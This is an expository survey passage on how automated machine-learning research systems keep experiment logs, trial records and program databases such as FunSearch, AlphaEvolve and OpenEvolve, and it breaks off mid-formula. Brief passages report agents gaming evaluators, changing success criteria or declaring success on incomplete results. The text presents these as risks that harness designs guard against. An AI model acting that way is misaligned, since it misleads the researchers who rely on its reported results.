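# Experiment Logs, Program Databases and Persistent Memory in Automated Machine Learning Research

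## The experiment loop and what the model forgets

In automated machine learning research, language models run experiments on machine-learning systems, and people make few or no choices between experiments. A language model is a program that continues text. Current ones can write working code, so a person can give one a training script and a goal and leave it to edit and test the script repeatedly. The goals tend to be narrow and measurable, such as shortening a training run or speeding up a routine for a graphics processor. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports three automated research runs with 1,197 experiments in total. People set up the tasks but then did not choose proposals or repair failed ones.

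These systems work in a loop. The model reads a description of the task and some account of earlier work, proposes a change with a reason for it, and edits the code. A separate program, the evaluator, runs the edited code and returns a score or a cause of failure. The surrounding software, called the harness (or scaffold), records the outcome, assembles the next prompt and calls the model again. One pass through the loop, with its proposal, code and measured result, is a trial.

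The model has to be unable to change the evaluator. Ning and colleagues point out that if the script being revised could report its own running time, a model could improve the reported number without speeding up the training run. Their harness therefore times the run from an outer script that the model does not edit.

Most trials improve nothing, so most of what such a system finds out is which changes do not help. Across the three runs, 45 of the 1,197 trials beat the best score so far, and 592 ran properly without beating it. The other 560 mostly crashed, exceeded a time or size limit, or fell below a required accuracy.

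### Fixed weights and short sessions

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Research harnesses usually keep these fixed while the loop runs. *Épi* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), for example, does this in a system that searches for new mathematical results. When the weights are fixed, a failed trial doesn't change the model, so it can affect the next proposal only if the text the model reads beforehand contains some trace of it.

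That text has a maximum length, called the context window, which is measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). A session is a stretch of work in which the model's own earlier steps stay in the window. It ends when the window fills or the harness stops it; Ning and colleagues allow 200 rounds of tool use. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in a post quoted in VentureBeat's *Anthropic says it solved the long-running AI agent problem* that "each new session begins with no memory of what came before."

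A longer context window postpones the problem, but the model has to read more with each trial. In *Remember, Don't Re-read*, Jabbarvaziri (2026) had a model speed up a deliberately slow Python function over 40 trials, using a harness that re-sent every earlier version and its timing. Each trial added 2,000 to 4,000 tokens, and by trial 40 the prompt had passed 80,000. If every trial adds *k* tokens, the prompt after *n* trials holds about *kn* tokens, and the prompts of the whole run add up to about *kn*²/2. Doubling the number of trials therefore quadruples the number of tokens the model reads. Even a million-token window eventually fills, and Osmani notes in *Long-running Agents* that a model's performance declines well before then.

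### Five trials and a sixth

In one run by Ning and colleagues, the system had to shorten the training of a small image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The starting script took 26.356 seconds, averaged over ten executions, and any faster version had to keep a mean accuracy of at least 0.96. The system made 97 trials, and five of them show how it reached the final script.

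Trial 7 removed most of the accuracy checks that the script ran during training, because the evaluator made them redundant. Trial 8 shortened the training. Trial 30 trimmed the run again, though the paper attributes this to a shorter schedule in one place and fewer checks in another. By trial 60, the script made 42 passes over the data instead of the original 45 and took larger steps when adjusting the classifier. It finished in 25.1650 seconds, but the evaluator disqualified it because its accuracy was 0.95956, just below the required 0.96. Trial 70 changed only the warm-up, the opening stretch in which the step size climbs to its peak, cutting it from 10 to 5 per cent of the run. This raised accuracy to 0.96008 and reduced the time to 25.1464 seconds, 4.59 per cent below the original.

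Suppose the session ends there and the harness has saved only the best script. In a new session, the model must make a sixth proposal. It can read the 42 passes and the 5 per cent warm-up in the script, but the script doesn't record rejected changes, so the model can't see that the same code with a 10 per cent warm-up failed. Nor does the script show that the current version meets the accuracy requirement by only 0.00008. Restoring the longer warm-up would therefore seem reasonable, as would removing layers from the network, which the system had already tried several times, usually losing too much accuracy. In all, 81 of the 97 trials missed the accuracy requirement.

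Ning and colleagues wrote both kinds of prompt for another of their tasks. The full version contains a leaderboard, a summary of earlier hypotheses and their outcomes, and the ten latest trials with scores and verdicts. The stripped version contains the best trial's number and score, a pointer to the current code and a request to edit it.

### From history to context

Yuan, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *LabBook*, put the design problem into a formula:

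$$c_t = \Gamma(H_{t-1};\, \tau), \qquad x_t \sim A_\theta(\,\cdot \mid \tau,\, c_t)$$

Here τ is the task description, and *H*ₜ₋₁ is the history before trial *t*, which lists every earlier program in order with the evaluator's output for each. The function Γ turns that history into a context *c*ₜ. The model *A*, with weights θ, reads the task and the context and produces the next program, *x*ₜ. The sign ∼ means that the program is a random draw, so the same context can lead to different programs.

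The weights θ have no subscript *t* because they do not change between trials, so anything the system gains from experience has to pass through Γ.

Γ can return anything from nothing, which makes every trial a fresh guess, to the whole history, which works only until the history outgrows the context window. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (Tam, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) includes this limit in its version of the formula, requiring the task description, standing rules, selected lessons and history to fit together into 32,000 tokens. Under such a limit Γ has to leave things out, and the selection rule determines what is lost. Showing only the latest trials drops the early ones, while a summary loses exact code and numbers. A rule that showed only the best valid programs would have hidden trial 60 in the CIFAR-10 run, the near miss that led directly to the final improvement.

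### What a harness can store

Γ can draw only on what the harness has saved, and harnesses save four rather different things.

An experiment log is the complete list of trials with their code, scores and failures. The harness appends to it and never rewrites it. Each row in Ning and colleagues' log has the hypothesis, the trial it built on, the score, the timings and a status such as "crash" or "disqualified". The agent in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) must read its log at the start of each session and add an entry before it submits an experiment. A log like this would include Trial 60's exact accuracy and the verdict against it.

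A program database holds scored programs, and the harness picks some for the model to modify or combine into new code. A disqualified program makes a poor starting point. Yuan and colleagues call this selection a lossy form of memory, because an attempt that is never picked can vanish from later prompts even when it exposed a useful failure.

A digest, or notebook, is a short written account of one trial or of the whole line of work. *Enabling Long-Horizon Systems Research* (2026) describes a system called Engram, in which each agent ends its turn by saving code, scores and measurements to an archive. It then writes a separate digest of what it tried, what failed and why, and what to try next. The next agent reads the digest first and fetches only what it needs from the archive. A notebook can be much smaller than a log. After 50 trials on a circle-packing problem, Yuan and colleagues had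 a log of 581 kilobytes and a notebook of 2.3 kilobytes.

A fourth store holds lessons and ideas, which are less closely tied to any single trial. A lesson is advice for reuse. Based on trials 60 and 70, a model might write that ending the warm-up earlier can repair a shortened run that narrowly misses its accuracy target. One failure and one repair are weak evidence for a rule, and the model may rely on it in later trials where it is false. Tam and colleagues have the model write such lessons as it works and choose among them before each new attempt. Huang and colleagues also store dead ends, with the reasons for abandoning them. An idea store lists research directions, tried and untried, so that the model can pick a new one.

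Any of these can be ordinary files. Anthropic's *Memory tool*, for example, gives Claude a directory whose files persist between sessions. Claude can edit and delete those files, so the directory doesn't guarantee, as an append-only log does, that earlier entries stay unchanged.

### The test tasks

Researchers compare harnesses on a fairly small set of shared tasks. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) collects 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best predictor for a given dataset. An agent has 24 hours for each competition, according to *AutoMLGen* (2025), and local grading code lets researchers compare its results with the human leaderboard. The usual measure is the share of competitions in which the agent would have won a medal. The best system of 2024 reached at least bronze in 16.9 per cent of competitions. In November 2026 Tam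 and colleagues reported 72.7 per cent, but on an easier subset of 22 competitions.

In KernelBench, a model writes graphics-processor code that does the same work as a given program in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. The evaluator checks that the outputs agree and then compares the speeds. In OpenAI's PaperBench, an agent is given a published machine-learning paper and must reproduce the results, writing the code from scratch. Its work is graded against a detailed rubric.

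Ning and colleagues used two training tasks besides CIFAR-10. In Parameter Golf, the goal is to build the language model that best predicts a fixed body of text. The code and model together must stay under 16 megabytes, and training must take less than ten minutes on eight processors. In NanoChat-D12, the agent has 90 minutes of training to raise a small language model's score on a standard set of tests.

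Mathematical problems are popular because a program can check an answer directly. In the common version of circle packing, the goal is to place 26 circles in a unit square without overlap so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. In the Heilbronn problem for convex regions, the goal is to arrange points (13 in the version Yuan and colleagues use) so that the smallest triangle they form is as large as possible relative to the region they span. Improvements can be tiny. Huang and colleagues count a packing of 34 pentagons as a record because it reduced the side of the surrounding triangle from 12.9814 to 12.9756.

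### How the systems developed, and what is in dispute

The main families of system arrived within about three years. Program search came first, with Google DeepMind's FunSearch around the start of 2024 and AlphaEvolve in 2025. Both derive new programs from a database of scored ones. The AI Scientist (2024) extended automation to generating research ideas and writing papers, while AIDE, already in use that year, arranged candidate solutions in a tree. In March 2026, Karpathy's *autoresearch* reduced the loop to one editable file and five-minute training runs. By the autumn of 2026, researchers were studying memory as a separate subject, and the papers by Yuan, Huang, Tam and their colleagues all date from October and November.

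Interest in memory is tied to a larger disagreement about automating AI research. Some forecasters regard the lack of accumulated project knowledge as a barrier. A person who has spent a year on one codebase has a feel for it that the notes do not contain, and a model that starts again from the notes each time never acquires it. Others expect good records to be enough. Kahn (2026), in *'The Karpathy Loop'*, reports that Karpathy answered critics who saw nothing new in autoresearch by saying that it was a language model "learning from previous experiments". The agent learns by reading about those experiments, since the loop changes the code of a smaller model and not the agent's own weights.

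Results so far give the second camp some support. Using models with fixed weights and an external memory, Huang and colleagues set 120 records on mathematical and optimisation problems in a few days. However, those problems have exact evaluators, and the number of records does not show how much the memory contributed compared with the strength of the underlying models. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) tests the effect of memory more directly by running the same agent through a series of research tasks twice, once with its session and files carried over from task to task and once with a clean start each time.

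The answer may also change from one model to the next. Harnesses rest on assumptions about what a model cannot do unaided, and Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* warns that these assumptions become outdated as models improve. Its example is a harness that cleared the context at intervals because Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early as its context window filled.

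## Recording a trial

The model that reads a log entry usually has no other access to the trial, and the code may have changed since the run. The entry therefore has to contain everything needed to repeat the trial, build on it or rule it out.

### The fields of an entry

In the runs by Ning and colleagues, each agent specialises in a part of the training script and starts a trial by calling a submission tool. The tool requires the agent's role, a one-sentence hypothesis, the expected change in score, and the number of the parent trial, whose code the agent modified. When the trial ends, the harness adds a summary of the code change, the measured score and its difference from the previous best. It also records a status, the training and evaluation times, the size of the submission and the reason for any failure.

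The log includes the hypothesis because a code change rarely shows why someone made it. The agent records the score change it expects before the run, so a later reader can compare the prediction with the result. The parent number identifies the version that the change was tested on, which matters because an edit that helps one script may do nothing for another. The harness also uses parent numbers to arrange the rows into a family tree, so an agent can retrieve a whole branch with one command.

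A trial's timings can matter more than its score. In the NanoChat-D12 run, trial 7 changed the code for attention, the part of the model that relates words to one another, so that all 12 layers used a faster routine. The benchmark score rose modestly, from 0.1618 to 0.1695, but the timings showed that training now left much of its 90-minute allowance unused. Trial 20 used the spare time to train on more text, which raised the score to 0.2029, the largest gain of the run. Further extensions brought it to 0.2241.

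When a trial crashes, the harness saves the innermost error line and the place in the training script where the error arose. Ning and colleagues argue that this makes an agent less likely to resubmit the same broken edit with superficial changes.

An entry also needs to identify the evaluator, because the same code can score differently under different measurement rules. The unmodified CIFAR-10 script took 27.3000 seconds under its original author's protocol and 26.3560 under the one Ning and colleagues used. A log that mixed the two would show a 3.5 per cent speed-up due only to the change of protocol, about three-quarters of the 4.59 per cent that the whole search achieved. Ning and colleagues avoid this by fixing the harness before a run starts and keeping results from an older version out of their main comparison.

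Wong (2026), in *Evaluating Governed LLM-Driven ML Experimentation*, stores hashes with every trial. A hash is a short string computed from a file's contents, so it changes when the file does. The hashes exposed a fault in how the harness reset a task, and Wong reran the affected trials.

### Rows and prose

If each entry is a row with fixed columns, a program can sort, count and filter the log. Agents do this often when they can. In the Parameter Golf run, 57.9 per cent of the shell commands that Ning and colleagues could parse read the shared record files, mostly to extract part of the tree. The prompt for one specialist includes an instruction to count how many trials have already changed a setting, and to choose a different setting if its own role has recently tried that one more than five times. If the log were free prose, the model would have to read every entry to get the count.

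Prose can record reasoning that doesn't fit in a table column. *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a guide to research with AI agents, asks for a written subsection on every experiment, including failures, with its goal, method, results, analysis and next steps. It adds a rule: "If it is not in the report, it did not happen." One reason is that a result held only in the context window is lost when the harness clears or condenses the window. The rule also stops the agent from relying on a supposed result that it never wrote down.

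*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* combines the two by having the agent fill in a fixed template with prose. Before submitting a job, the agent writes down its motivation, any earlier research behind the idea, the exact change and the computing budget. After the run, it adds the score, the difference from the current best and a short interpretation. The agent ends its turn as soon as it submits a job, and the median run lasted about two and a half hours, the longest six days. The first half of the entry preserves the agent's reasons over that gap, and because the agent writes them before seeing the result, it cannot adjust them to fit. Yuan and colleagues keep the two forms separate, with a uniform log of every trial and one free-form document for the conclusions.

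### Keeping the failures

Wong compared a log from a harness that saves only successful trials with a complete log of the same 50 trials, and the success-only log omitted 43 of them. If every trial fails, as all 120 did in one arm of Wong's study, a success-only log would be empty and look the same as one from an experiment that never ran.

A trial that crashes the harness can also go missing from the log. Wong's harness guards against this by writing a marker file before each run and deleting it once the entry is complete. If the marker is still there when the harness next starts, it adds a failure entry for the interrupted trial before another can run. This design guarantees a complete entry for every trial, and all 1,445 trials in the study have one.

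Complete records are useful for auditing. Wang (2026), in *Negative Knowledge as Failure-aware Shared Memory for AutoResearch*, tested whether reading about failures also helps a model do better on scientific programming tasks. After a failed attempt, a second model wrote a short record of the approach, what happened, the likely reason and a recommended alternative. Some fields allowed only set values. For example, the recommended action could be to retry, change the method, narrow the claim or abandon the route.

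On the first attempt, agents passed 31.6 per cent of the tasks. Fresh agents with no record did no better on a second attempt, while those given one failure record passed 36.8 per cent. Wang also showed agents three failed attempts, either as raw code and output or condensed into one record. Agents with the raw code and output passed 44.7 per cent, and agents with the condensed record passed 47.4 per cent while reading 28 per cent less text. These percentages are consistent with a set of 38 tasks. If so, the single failure record gained two tasks and the condensed record gained one over the raw output, which is encouraging but weak evidence.

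In a second test, Wang gave agents three new problems, with or without records from earlier work on related equations. The agents solved none without records, one with only the records of successes, and all three with only the records of failures. Wang's explanation is that methods that work on one equation often fail on a related one, and the failure records show where. Three problems are too few to establish that records of failures are generally more useful than records of successes.

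### Who writes the result

The agent should write the hypothesis because it proposed the trial, but it is a poor choice to write the result. *FARS* (2026), which describes a fully automated research system, warns that an agent may add experiments nobody requested, change the criteria for success or declare success on incomplete results. These problems are hard to detect afterwards when the same agent runs the experiment and reports on it.

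Wong therefore has the agent propose an edit and leaves the rest of the trial to a separate program, the control plane. The control plane first checks that the edit touches only permitted files. It then starts the run, reads the score, applies a fixed rule to keep or discard the change, and writes the log entry. If an edit changes the test data, the control plane rejects it before training and logs it as invalid.

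A rule can determine whether a score improved, but explaining a failure usually requires interpretation. Wang assigns that interpretation to the second model because it is given only the files the attempt left, not the first agent's account of how close it came to succeeding.

Other systems accept the agent's verdict and limit how much depends on it. In *Mining the Design Space of Multi-Agent Workflows* (2026), the agent labels its own trials, but the paper treats the labels as an aid to reproducing the run, not as inputs to its predictive model. The measured values are in a separate file.

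### From a journal to a tree

The best-known systems made these choices differently, and the differences matter most when a change fails and the system goes back to earlier code.

*The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) gives a model a working training script and a research idea from a separate list. The model plans a series of experiments and runs the first. If the run crashes or takes too long, the harness returns the error and the model can try up to four repairs. The model then reads the results, writes notes "in the style of an experimental journal" and revises its plan before the next experiment. After at most five experiments, the notes and plots supply the material for a paper.

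Each experiment in this system builds on the code of the one before, and the model has to edit the script back to undo a change. A prose note may not identify the exact version that produced a result. This is a minor problem over five experiments, because the model can still see its whole execution history, but it would be serious over several hundred.

*AIDE* (Jiang, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) replaced the line of experiments with a tree. Each node holds a complete script and its score, and each link connects a script to an attempted improvement. The harness picks a script, the model makes one change to it, the evaluator scores the result, and the harness adds it to the tree as a new node. Because the model makes only one change at a time, any difference in score has an identifiable cause. The tree keeps both the parent script and the failed one, so the harness doesn't need to revert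 anything. It can also return to a broken script and ask the model to debug it from the error log.

AIDE preserves failed code well but records little about the kind of failure. Wong examined the released program in November 2026 and found that a failed node carries a "buggy" flag and the type of error, but no finer category. Either a crash or a language model's review of the output can set the flag. AIDE saves its whole tree after every step, so a crashed run loses only the trial in progress, but each save overwrites the previous one. *ConflictGuide* (2026) adapts AIDE so that a separate program validates and trains every candidate and computes its scores, and no language model supplies a number.

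*The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) adopted the tree and stored more in each node. A node holds the plan, the script, any error trace, the running time and the scores, along with the plotting code, the figures and written feedback from two models, one of which inspects the figures. The harness also keeps track of the settings it has already tested so that it doesn't repeat them.

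Its status field is still coarse. A node counts as buggy if its code crashes or if a figure has a missing legend or unclear labels. A sound experiment with a badly labelled chart has the same status as a broken one, and only the stored feedback distinguishes them. The search also runs in four stages, each starting from the best node of the previous stage. A rejected script from an early stage may survive in storage, but it is no longer in the tree the system is extending.

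### Keep or discard

Karpathy's autoresearch went back to a single line of development. The agent edits one training script and commits the new version to git. If the score improves, that commit becomes the next starting point; otherwise, the agent resets the script to the previous version. Either way, it adds a line to a results log. The agent's instructions are in a file called program.md, to which people may add findings from earlier runs. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026), which describes using autoresearch on two book-recommendation systems, lists the transfer of findings across runs as one of the benefits.

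*An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (2026) uses a log of this kind for economic forecasting, where the score is the forecast error and lower is better. Its instructions to the agent include four sample rows, with the descriptions reworded here:

| Commit | Error | Status | Description |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1b2c3d | 1.5012 | keep | Starting point, a simple average |
| b2c3d4e | 1.4723 | keep | Leave-one-out cross-validation |
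| c3d4e5f | 1.4891 | discard | Different rule for choosing a penalty |
| d4e5f6g | 0.0000 | crash | Larger cross-validation ran out of memory |

There is no column for the parent. Under a strict keep-or-discard rule, each trial starts from the most recent row marked "keep", so the parent doesn't need to be recorded. The status column is essential because the crashed trial has an error of zero, which would otherwise mean a perfect forecast. The instructions therefore tell the agent to look for the lowest error among the kept rows only.

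The instructions also forbid the agent to commit the log to git. An untracked file survives a reset, so the log keeps the row for a discarded trial after the trial's code is removed. The row still gives a commit identifier, but once the branch moves back, no branch contains that commit, and git eventually deletes commits that nothing refers to. After that, only a score and a few words of description remain from the third trial. To try the same penalty rule on a better starting point, a model would have to write it again, and might write it differently.

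Git can preserve the rejected code too. *KAPSO* (2026) describes a system that gives each experiment its own branch, which holds the code and the output of the run. Later experiments can start from any branch. The agent in *Mining the Design Space of Multi-Agent Workflows* works on one branch and never rewinds it. It commits the training script and scores for every attempt, including discarded and crashed ones. Each run overwrites the large model files, since anyone can regenerate them from the saved script.

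### Trial 587 and its repair

Ning and colleagues also use "keep" and "discard", but only for trials that ran within the rules. The harness gives each remaining trial one of seven other labels.

| Status | When the harness assigns it |
|---|---|
| Keep | A valid run beats the best earlier score |
| Discard | A valid run does not beat it |
| Preflight crash | The syntax check or job submission fails before training |
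| Crash | Training fails without a readable score, or packing fails afterwards |
| Size blocked | The submission exceeds 16 megabytes |
| Training overrun | Training exceeds its time limit by more than five seconds |
| Evaluation overrun | Evaluation exceeds its time limit |
| Disqualified | Mean accuracy on CIFAR-10 is below 0.96 |
| Harness abort | The harness or computing cluster loses track of the job |

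The harness leaves aborted trials out of the recent history in the prompt, because a lost job has no bearing on whether the idea was good.

Trial 587 shows the value of storing numbers alongside the label. It belongs to the Parameter Golf run, which scores a model by the average number of bits it needs to encode each byte of unseen text, so lower is better. The rules let a model keep training during the test on text it has already been scored on. Trial 587 added a term called z-loss to the training objective for those updates only. It scored 1.072431, but its code and compressed model together exceeded the 16,000,000-byte limit by 2,056 bytes.

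The harness checks the submission's size before training and again when it packs the finished model. Trial 587 got through training and evaluation, so its row had a score as well as the exact excess. The score showed that the idea was promising, and the submission was only 0.013 per cent too large. Trial 596 kept the z-loss and made room by shrinking the source code, which counts towards the limit, without changing how the model's weights were compressed. It came to 15,995,930 bytes and scored 1.072251, a new best. The remaining 304 trials lowered the score by only another 0.000041.

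If the entry had read "z-loss during evaluation: failed", the next agent could not have known whether the code had crashed, the evaluation had run too long or the predictions had got worse. It could reasonably have dropped the idea, and z-loss might have ended up on the prompt's short list of approaches that earlier sessions tried without success. The label "size blocked" would have been better, but without the score an agent couldn't tell whether the idea was worth repairing, and without the byte count it might have removed far more of the model than necessary.

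Ning and colleagues picked this case after the run because it ended well, and they did not test what would have happened without the byte count. In a separate experiment, they removed all the record's fields at once. The record is also incomplete for rejected trials. The tool that agents use to read old code covers kept trials, and the public archive omits the code of rejected ones, so an outside reader can learn how far trial 587 exceeded the limit but can't rerun it.

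The near miss in the CIFAR-10 run was also recognizable only because a number was recorded. The harness disqualified trial 60 and left its score blank so that it could not count as a record, but still returned its time and accuracy to the agents. The label alone would not have distinguished it from 80 other disqualified trials, many of them much less promising. From the recorded shortfall of 0.00044, the agents could see that a small fix, such as trial 70's shorter warm-up, might be enough.

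It is less certain that the warm-up caused the improvement. Accuracy rose by 0.00052 between the two trials, or about five images in a test set of 10,000. Each figure is an average over ten runs, but a gap that small could still be partly chance. Judging this requires knowing how much the ten runs varied, which is not among the columns Ning and colleagues list. The AI Scientist-v2 records this variation by repeating its best experiment with different random starting values at the end of each stage, then storing the mean and standard deviation.

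## Storing programs so that good and different ones survive

A log can preserve every trial, but the next trial has to start from a particular piece of code. Karpathy's autoresearch always starts from the best version so far, a method called hill climbing. It stalls once no small change to that version improves the score, even if a quite different program would do better. With a program database, the harness can also start from a program that currently scores lower.

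*EvoX* (Liu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of assigning language models to graphics processors. A program that puts each model on the least busy processor soon stops improving, and doing better requires treating the task as a packing problem. The first packing program may well score below a polished version of the least-busy rule, and a harness that kept only the best program would discard it before the model writing the programs could develop it.

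*ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) reports this stalling on the circle-packing problem. Hill climbing improved quickly and then levelled off, while a rule that spread its choices over several good programs kept improving. Starting every trial from the original program did worst. The score should therefore influence the choice of parent program but not determine it alone.

### Islands and clusters in FunSearch

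*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced FunSearch, the template for most later program databases. A person supplies an evaluator and a program with one function left to improve. The harness shows the language model two stored versions of that function, labelled v0 and v1 in order of rising score, followed by the header of an empty function, v2, which the model completes. Two examples worked better than one, and further examples added little. The harness stores the new function only if it runs correctly, so the database has no record of failures.

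FunSearch divides its database into islands, which all begin with a copy of the same program. For each prompt, the harness picks an island at random, takes both examples from it and stores the new function there. The descendants of one strong program can therefore displace only the programs on their own island.

Every four hours, the harness ranks the islands by their best program and empties the lower half. It restarts each empty island with the best program from a randomly chosen surviving island. This ends stalled searches and gives promising ones more time, but it also deletes every unusual program on the emptied islands, including any that might later have led to better programs.

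Near-copies can still fill an island. The evaluator runs each function on several inputs, and FunSearch groups functions with identical scores on all of them into a cluster. Suppose an island holds ninety functions that each score 10 on one input and 20 on the other, and one function that scores 12 and 17. A harness that picked individual functions directly would rarely choose the one that differs. FunSearch picks a cluster first, so the ninety functions count as one option.

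The probability of picking cluster *i* depends on its score *sᵢ*, for example the mean over all inputs:

$$P_i = \frac{\exp(s_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(s_j/T)}, \qquad T = T_0\left(1 - \frac{n \bmod N}{N}\right)$$

*T* is the temperature. When it is high, all clusters have similar probabilities, and when it is low, the best cluster is picked almost every time. *n* is the number of functions on the island, and *T*₀ and *N* are constants that the user sets. As the island grows, *n* mod *N* counts up from 0 to *N* − 1 and starts again. The temperature therefore falls in equal steps from *T*₀ to *T*₀/*N* and then jumps back to *T*₀, so sampling on each island alternates between covering many clusters and concentrating on the best ones.

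Within the chosen cluster, where all functions have the same scores, FunSearch favours shorter ones, which people can read more easily. Romera-Paredes and colleagues noticed a symmetry in one of the functions FunSearch found. By restricting the search to symmetric solutions, they improved a mathematical bound from 2.2184 to 2.2202.

FunSearch's best-known result concerns cap sets, which are sets of points on a grid with no three in a line. In eight dimensions, it found a set of 512 points, larger than any known before. Only 4 of 140 runs found it, so FunSearch still needed many separate runs even with islands within each run. The results took about a million samples from the model.

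### The MAP-Elites grid and AlphaEvolve

FunSearch clusters programs by their scores, so two programs that work quite differently share a cluster if their scores match. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) describes an older algorithm, MAP-Elites, that separates solutions by features the user chooses. For programs, these might be code length and difference from other stored programs. The harness divides each feature into ranges to form a grid and keeps only the highest-scoring program in each cell.

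*GAE* (2026) states what this rule guarantees. If *f* is the score and *A*[*c*] is the program in cell *c*, the total over all occupied cells is

$$\mathrm{QD}(A) = \sum_{c\,:\,A[c]\neq\emptyset} f(A[c])$$

Each replacement raises one term in the total, and filling an empty cell adds a new one, so the total can never fall as long as scores are not negative. This does not guarantee that the single best program will improve faster, but Mouret and Clune report that it usually does, because the algorithm explores more of the possible solutions.

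AlphaEvolve is Google DeepMind's successor to FunSearch. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) reports that the system edits whole files and needs thousands of samples, whereas FunSearch used millions. In each round, the harness draws a parent program and several "inspirations", which are other stored programs for the model to learn from. The prompt includes them with their scores, and the model returns edits to the parent.

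Novikov and colleagues say little about how the database works beyond noting that its algorithm is inspired by MAP-Elites and island models. Their ablation compares the full system with one that gives the model the same initial program every time. On two mathematical tasks, with three runs each, the full system did much better. Stored programs helped, but the comparison removes the islands, the grid and the inspirations together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of each.

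Google now sells AlphaEvolve as a cloud service. According to Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent*, Google runs the database and builds the prompts, while the customer supplies the evaluator. Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference* sets out how a scored program enters the database:

1. The service creates an entry with a link to the parent, and a model writes the code.
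2. The customer's evaluator collects the program along with a lock token, a code that reserves it for that evaluator.
3. The evaluator runs the program and returns the scores with the same token. It can add short notes for later prompts, such as "Passed 5 out of 5 unit tests."
4. The service saves the scores and notes, and adds the program to the pool of possible parents.

The token stops two machines from scoring the same program. The service maximises every score, so a customer who wants a shorter running time must submit the time as a negative number. Customers with several scores can also set how often parents come from the Pareto frontier, the set of programs that no other program beats on one score without losing on another. Novikov and colleagues found that optimising several scores often improved results even when only one of them mattered, possibly because programs that excel in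 different ways give the model more varied examples.

### OpenEvolve and migration

Most researchers who want a working combination of islands and grids use OpenEvolve, an open-source program modelled on AlphaEvolve. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) describes how OpenEvolve stores programs. A new program joins its parent's island and competes for a cell in that island's grid. A separate elite archive lists the top programs from all islands.

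*Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (2026) breaks OpenEvolve into components that can be added one at a time. In its account, the parent program usually comes from the elite archive and occasionally from elsewhere. The grid supplies the inspirations and does not affect the choice of parent, so the model reads a variety of programs but mostly edits the top ones.

Islands also exchange programs, which OpenEvolve calls migration. FunSearch does this only when it restarts an island, but OpenEvolve periodically copies strong programs to other islands. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) describes a related system that by default holds up to 25 programs on five islands and migrates the best ones to neighbouring islands every 25 steps. *RankEvolve* (2026), which applies the method to search-engine algorithms, does not let a program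 migrate twice, because duplicates would otherwise accumulate.

*CodeEvolve* (2025) tested how closely islands should be connected, comparing no migration, a ring in which each island exchanges programs with two neighbours, and free exchange among all islands. Migration was important for the best results, but too much of it reduced diversity. The paper also found that the system needed a MAP-Elites grid to surpass AlphaEvolve's results. This is more direct evidence for the grid than AlphaEvolve's own ablation, although it comes from mathematical problems with fast, exact evaluators.

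*Progress over Points* (Jin, Hendryx and Nath, 2025) applied a modified OpenEvolve to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed accuracy as fast as possible on eight graphics processors. Each prompt combined top programs with a random selection from the rest. After about 900 programs, the system had cut the leading script's time from 175.2 to 172.68 seconds, mainly by storing some large tables of weights in a less precise number format. This 1.4 per cent gain was similar to recent human improvements. Jin and colleagues did not run the search without the database, so the database's contribution is unknown.

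All these databases depend on an evaluator that programs can't exploit. A program that scores highly by exploiting a flaw in the evaluator will keep legitimate programs with lower scores out of its cell, and migration can carry it to other islands. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) adds a second agent that reviews each candidate before storage and rejects any that exploit the evaluator.

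### Six programs in a small grid

An invented example shows which programs the grid keeps and how temperature affects the next choice. Suppose six programs arrive in alphabetical order. The grid sorts them by length, split at 100 lines, and by difference from the other stored programs, split at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Program | Score | Lines | Difference | Cell | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
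| A | 0.90 | 80 | 0.2 | Short, similar | Kept |
| B | 0.88 | 90 | 0.1 | Short, similar | Rejected, because A scores higher |
| C | 0.70 | 85 | 0.7 | Short, different | Kept |
| D | 0.80 | 150 | 0.3 | Long, similar | Kept until E arrives |
| E | 0.84 | 170 | 0.2 | Long, similar | Replaces D |
| F | 0.60 | 160 | 0.8 | Long, different | Kept |

The grid ends with A, C, E and F. It rejected B, the second-best of the six programs, and kept F, the worst. A database that kept only the four highest-scoring programs would hold A, B, D and E, which are all similar to one another.

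The harness now picks a parent from the four survivors, applying FunSearch's formula to individual programs instead of clusters. At a temperature of 0.5, program A has a weight of exp(0.90/0.5) = 6.05, and the four weights add up to 18.79, so the probability of picking A is 32.2 per cent.

| Program | Score | Probability at *T* = 0.5 | Probability at *T* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 32.2% | 57.7% |
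| E | 0.84 | 28.6% | 31.7% |
| C | 0.70 | 21.6% | 7.8% |
| F | 0.60 | 17.7% | 2.9% |

The two unusual programs, C and F, receive about 39 per cent of the picks at the higher temperature and about 11 per cent at the lower one. The grid stores them in both cases, but the model will seldom work on them at a low temperature. A database can therefore hold very different programs while the search stays narrow.

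The useful temperature also depends on the units of the score. If the same four scores ran from 60 to 90 instead of 0.60 to 0.90, A would be picked almost every time at a temperature of 0.5.

### Parent weights and near-copies in ShinkaEvolve

FunSearch's formula takes no account of how often the model has already worked on a program. ShinkaEvolve, from the company Sakana AI, lowers a program's chances each time it produces a child. Its archive has a fixed size and several islands, and the best program on each island never migrates, which helps to keep the islands distinct. Within an island, program *i* has the weight

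$$w_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\lambda(F_i - m)}} \times \frac{1}{1+N_i}$$

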